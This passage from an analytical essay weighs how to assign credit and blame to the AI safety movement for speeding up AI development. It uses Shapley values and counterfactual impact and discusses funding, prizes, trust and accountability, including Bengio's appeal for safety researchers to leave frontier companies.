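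The same grouping rule should apply to everyone. A workable rule is to treat people as a single actor if they could realistically have decided together at the time. By that test, the Singularity Institute was one actor in 2010 and so was Google after it bought DeepMind, but "the commercial developers" were several actors, and "the movement" probably consisted of several too. An analyst who still wants a figure for the movement as a whole can use the Owen value, provided she groups the firms by the same rule. She can also publish the results under the rival groupings. If those results include −1, 0 and +0.2, as they do here, she should report that the Shapley method gives no firm answer.

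## What the attribution is meant to decide

A decision-maker won't know what to do from a report that the movement's result lies between −1 and +0.2, even if the report is correct. A foundation wants to know whether to fund more recruitment, a prize committee has money to divide among people who have already done good work, and the public may want to know whom to blame for a dangerous race. Each decision requires different information about the past, so a method that suits one can mislead in another.

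### Whether to fund more of the same work

A foundation considering a grant needs to know how the world will differ if it makes the grant, which is the grant's expected counterfactual impact. Donors can't recover the money they spent in 2010, whether it did good or harm, so the AI risk movement's record matters here only as evidence about what the next grant will do.

80,000 Hours gives an estimate of this kind for BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full time. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and a funder would also need to know whether the next thousand students will be as interested as the first.

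Shapley shares would be a poor guide to such a choice because they describe a programme's average contribution, and the next grant may do much more or much less. Two organisations that run training programmes estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 will complete other kinds. Research fellowships may deserve most of the credit for the field's growth, but another research place could be worth less than a place for someone learning to run an organisation. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few from qualified people who wanted to help run it.

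The relative value of grants also changes over time. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* says that grants for recruiting and training seemed several times, perhaps ten times, more valuable than technical safety grants in 2021. The grantmaker who wrote it still thinks people underrate capacity-building, but now sees much better opportunities in technical work. One commenter expected that about half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Another participant, answering a separate question about whether little time is left, said that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Neither comment depends on what the movement did before 2016.

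### Whether new recruits still speed up AI

In July 2026 Ngo and a defender of safety research argued on LessWrong about how well the past predicts the next recruit's effect on AI progress. The defender began by arguing that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing AI but a much larger share of those working on safety. So as long as their research has some plausible way of helping, its effect on safety should matter more than its effect on capabilities.

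The MATS discussion illustrates this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a recruit adds 0.1% to the safety effort. Even if her work helps capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher's would, it adds only 0.01% to the capabilities effort. Someone from MATS thought one typical new safety researcher would make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10.

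Paul Christiano had reasoned similarly five years earlier in *AMA* (2021), an online question session. Asked to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, he answered that he would be a small part of the effort to push AI forward even if he worked on it full time. He thought people in his circle overestimated the danger of accidentally doing great harm, since changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of work.

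One participant objected that if the movement is broadly right about AI safety, it is probably also right about some things in AI development that other researchers get wrong. Its members might then contribute as much as a far larger number of ordinary researchers.

The objection can defeat the argument from shares. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the two percentage gains are equal if the average recruit to capabilities is worth ten ordinary capabilities researchers. Few recruits need to be exceptional for this to be true. If one in a thousand founds a laboratory that does as much for capabilities as 10,000 researchers (an invented figure), that person alone brings the average to ten. The MATS estimate leaves such people out because it is based on typical recruits.

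In his first reply in the 2026 exchange, Ngo said the argument from shares had been more plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He said those two companies account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress and are both closely tied to safety researchers.

The defender accepted the history but did not expect it to repeat itself. When Yudkowsky was writing about AGI in 2008, hardly anyone else took it seriously, so he made up a large part of the discussion and had an unusually talented audience. Safety advocates were a small fraction of everyone advancing AI but a much larger fraction of those who believed in AGI, so they helped to create the companies that aimed at it. Many employees of those companies now believe in AGI anyway, so someone persuaded by a friend to work on safety should speed up AI much less. The defender admitted that this was not clear-cut. The Coefficient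 Giving grantmaker made much the same argument, pointing to the enormous money and interest AI now attracts from people who have never worried about catastrophe.

Ngo answered that believing in AGI is different from thinking for oneself about what advanced AI will look like. He expected little original thinking from the many researchers who now talk about AGI because it has become respectable. People who think for themselves work out what comes next, and then often build it. He said most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI who believe in AGI still don't take superintelligence or *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building better successors) seriously. He thought Anthropic's staff do, and that this had helped the company catch up from far behind.

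This distinction may be starting to matter less. Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026) described all the leading companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a recruit who takes the idea seriously is no longer unusual. Ngo could still say that the next important idea will also look strange at first, and that people from the same circle may be the first to act on it.

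Ngo also insisted that helping to create the laboratories must count as capabilities work. Otherwise, he said, every estimate of how much safety work speeds up AI will be far too low. By his count, the safety community did a very significant fraction of the decade's capabilities work. This is right as a description of the past, but it changes the forecast for a new grant only if some recruits are still likely to found laboratories and one more laboratory would still make a difference. In the invented case, the movement's impact was −1 when no commercial developers took part and +2 when they were already racing. A funder could likewise believe that the movement's record is bad but that its next recruit will do good.

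But a funder still needs the record to judge how reliable the forecasters are. Christiano, a respected safety researcher, argued in 2021 that his own effect on AI progress was bound to be small, and within two years ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. He was speaking only for himself, and he founded no AI company. Still, the community has tended to underestimate its side effects, and the people making the estimates have often wanted to do the work anyway. A funder should allow for this when told that recruits now add almost no acceleration.

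### Dividing a reward

A reward is money or recognition for a result that already exists, and whoever offers it has to divide it among the people who produced the result.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a career for which several people and organizations could claim credit. In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for him to start safety research alongside his doctorate. He joined MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deception, and started Apollo Research to do it.

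Suppose a foundation offers $120,000 for the founding of Apollo, to be divided between Bostrom, the Fund, MATS and Hobbhahn, and that Apollo would not exist if any one of them had been missing. (Both assumptions are invented.) Each then has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole prize, and paying them all on that basis would cost $480,000. The Shapley value gives each $30,000, which adds up to the money available.

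Now suppose that either the grant or MATS would have been enough without the other. Bostrom and Hobbhahn are still necessary, so counterfactual payouts give them $120,000 each and give the Fund and MATS nothing, even though both contributed. The total is twice the foundation's budget. The Shapley value gives Bostrom and Hobbhahn $50,000 each and the other two $10,000 each.

Counterfactual payouts can also fall short. For two contributors, each payout is the joint value minus what the other would have achieved alone, so

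*total payouts − value of the result = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B)*

In the invented case, the safety gains were worth three years and needed both the movement and its receptive partners, so the difference was 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. A funder paying each side by its counterfactual impact would have paid for six years and received three. In the opposite case, either side alone would have produced four years' worth of gains and both together produced five, so the difference was 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. The funder would have paid for two years and received five.

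A committee could scale the payouts to fit its budget, but not if every contributor was replaceable, because every payout would then be zero. Scaling would also still leave the Fund and MATS with nothing in the second version of the Apollo example.

Using Shapley values to set rewards can discourage worthwhile work. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob can complete a project alone, and Alice could make it worth $10,000 more by doing work that costs her $7,000. If a funder pays out exactly what the project is worth, in Shapley shares, half of the improvement goes to Bob. Alice would get $5,000 and lose $2,000 overall, so she doesn't do the work. Under counterfactual payouts she would receive the full $10,000 and do the work, but Bob's payout would also rise by $10,000, so the funder would pay $20,000 for a $10,000 improvement. Any rule that pays out exactly the value of the result has the same weakness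 as Shapley shares, because it can't give both partners the full benefit of every improvement.

Claimants can also try to change the list of actors. In the first Apollo example, if MATS presented itself as two organisations that were both necessary, it would collect two of five equal shares, or $48,000 instead of $30,000. A prize committee therefore needs to announce its rule for grouping actors before anyone applies.

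### Trusting people on their record

Choosing whom to trust with the next project also requires a forecast, but about a person. Neither their share of past results nor their counterfactual impact helps much with that forecast, because good judgement often leads to bad outcomes. In the 2021 question session, Christiano guessed that about half of well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end.

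If he is roughly right, a single result is weak evidence of someone's judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of the choices of people with good judgement turn out well, compared with 45% for people with poor judgement, and that you start with a 50% chance that a person has good judgement. One bad outcome lowers that chance to 45%, and three independent ones lower it to about 35%. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which a critic might count as three bad outcomes for the movement, weren't independent, because the founders of each later company were reacting to an earlier one.

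People's predictions, and how they behaved when those predictions failed, are better evidence about them than a single outcome. Ngo uses this kind of evidence when he judges people by their candour instead of adding up consequences. Outcomes become informative when there are many of them, as with a grantmaker who has made hundreds of small grants, but hardly anyone has founded more than one AI laboratory.

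### Holding people to account

Shares are least useful for blame. The Shapley share of the damage assigned to each person who copies GPT-2 shrinks as more people join in, but someone who ignores a clear warning behaves no better because others ignore it too. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame suits this purpose better because it depends on what the actor expected, but it leaves out what else the actor could have done.

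Blame depends mainly on what people could foresee and what else they could have done. Few people in 2010 had any warning of a race between laboratories. By 2021 the argument that safety researchers might speed AI up was public, and anyone who joined a laboratory after that had less excuse for not considering it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Benton points out, so none of them can claim to be unaware of that risk.

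The companies' alternatives are harder to judge. Benton notes that companies that agreed to slow down together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law. That partly excuses them for not having made such an agreement, but it doesn't excuse a company for increasing its own pace, which no law requires.

Foresight and alternatives do not settle everything people mean by accountability. If it means paying compensation, someone has to decide how much each party owes, as the California court did when it divided damages among the makers of DES by market share. It would also be wrong to blame a junior engineer as much as a chief executive just because both had read the same warnings. Their blame differs mostly because the chief executive could have delayed a release, while the engineer could object or resign.

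### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He judges the companies' leaders by what they could foresee and what else they could have done. He says that researchers predicted most of the current harms years or decades in advance, and that the leaders spoke often about the risk without doing enough. He agrees with Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that "We have a choice in front of us", and adds that everyone involved has had that choice for many years. He applies the same standard to himself, admitting that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

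He says he is not judging employees who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He asks them whether they want to take part in work that could be bringing humanity close to disaster. This is an argument about participation, like Parfit's claim that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. It doesn't depend on how large an employee's share is, or on whether AI would arrive later if that employee resigned.

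But Bengio also argues from consequences. He thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but is short of time and people. Its need for staff gives him an interest in the answer, though it is also a reason to expect people would be useful there.

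Benton says that many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught between stopping, in which case less conscientious people will take their places, and continuing, in which case they may take part in enormous harm. A researcher who considers only participation has reason to leave no matter who replaces her, while one who considers only her counterfactual impact has to compare the results of staying and leaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her work at the company is worth 10, her replacement's would be worth 7, and her work at a non-profit would be worth 5. Leaving loses 3 at the company and gains 5 at the non-profit, so she should leave if only counterfactual impact matters.

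Bengio, however, is addressing many people at once, so their decisions can't be treated as fixed. If hundreds leave, the companies may run out of good replacements. With replacements worth only 2, each departure loses 8 and gains 5, so a successful appeal would do net harm. But losing hundreds of safety staff might also alarm governments or slow the companies down, which no single resignation would do. Bengio doesn't estimate either effect, and his case for leaving is stronger as an argument about participation than as a forecast of what leaving would achieve.

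Even avoiding participation in AI acceleration is hard. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, the outside evaluator that Beth Barnes runs, but Ngo had said in the July exchange that Barnes was underestimating how much METR itself contributes to acceleration.
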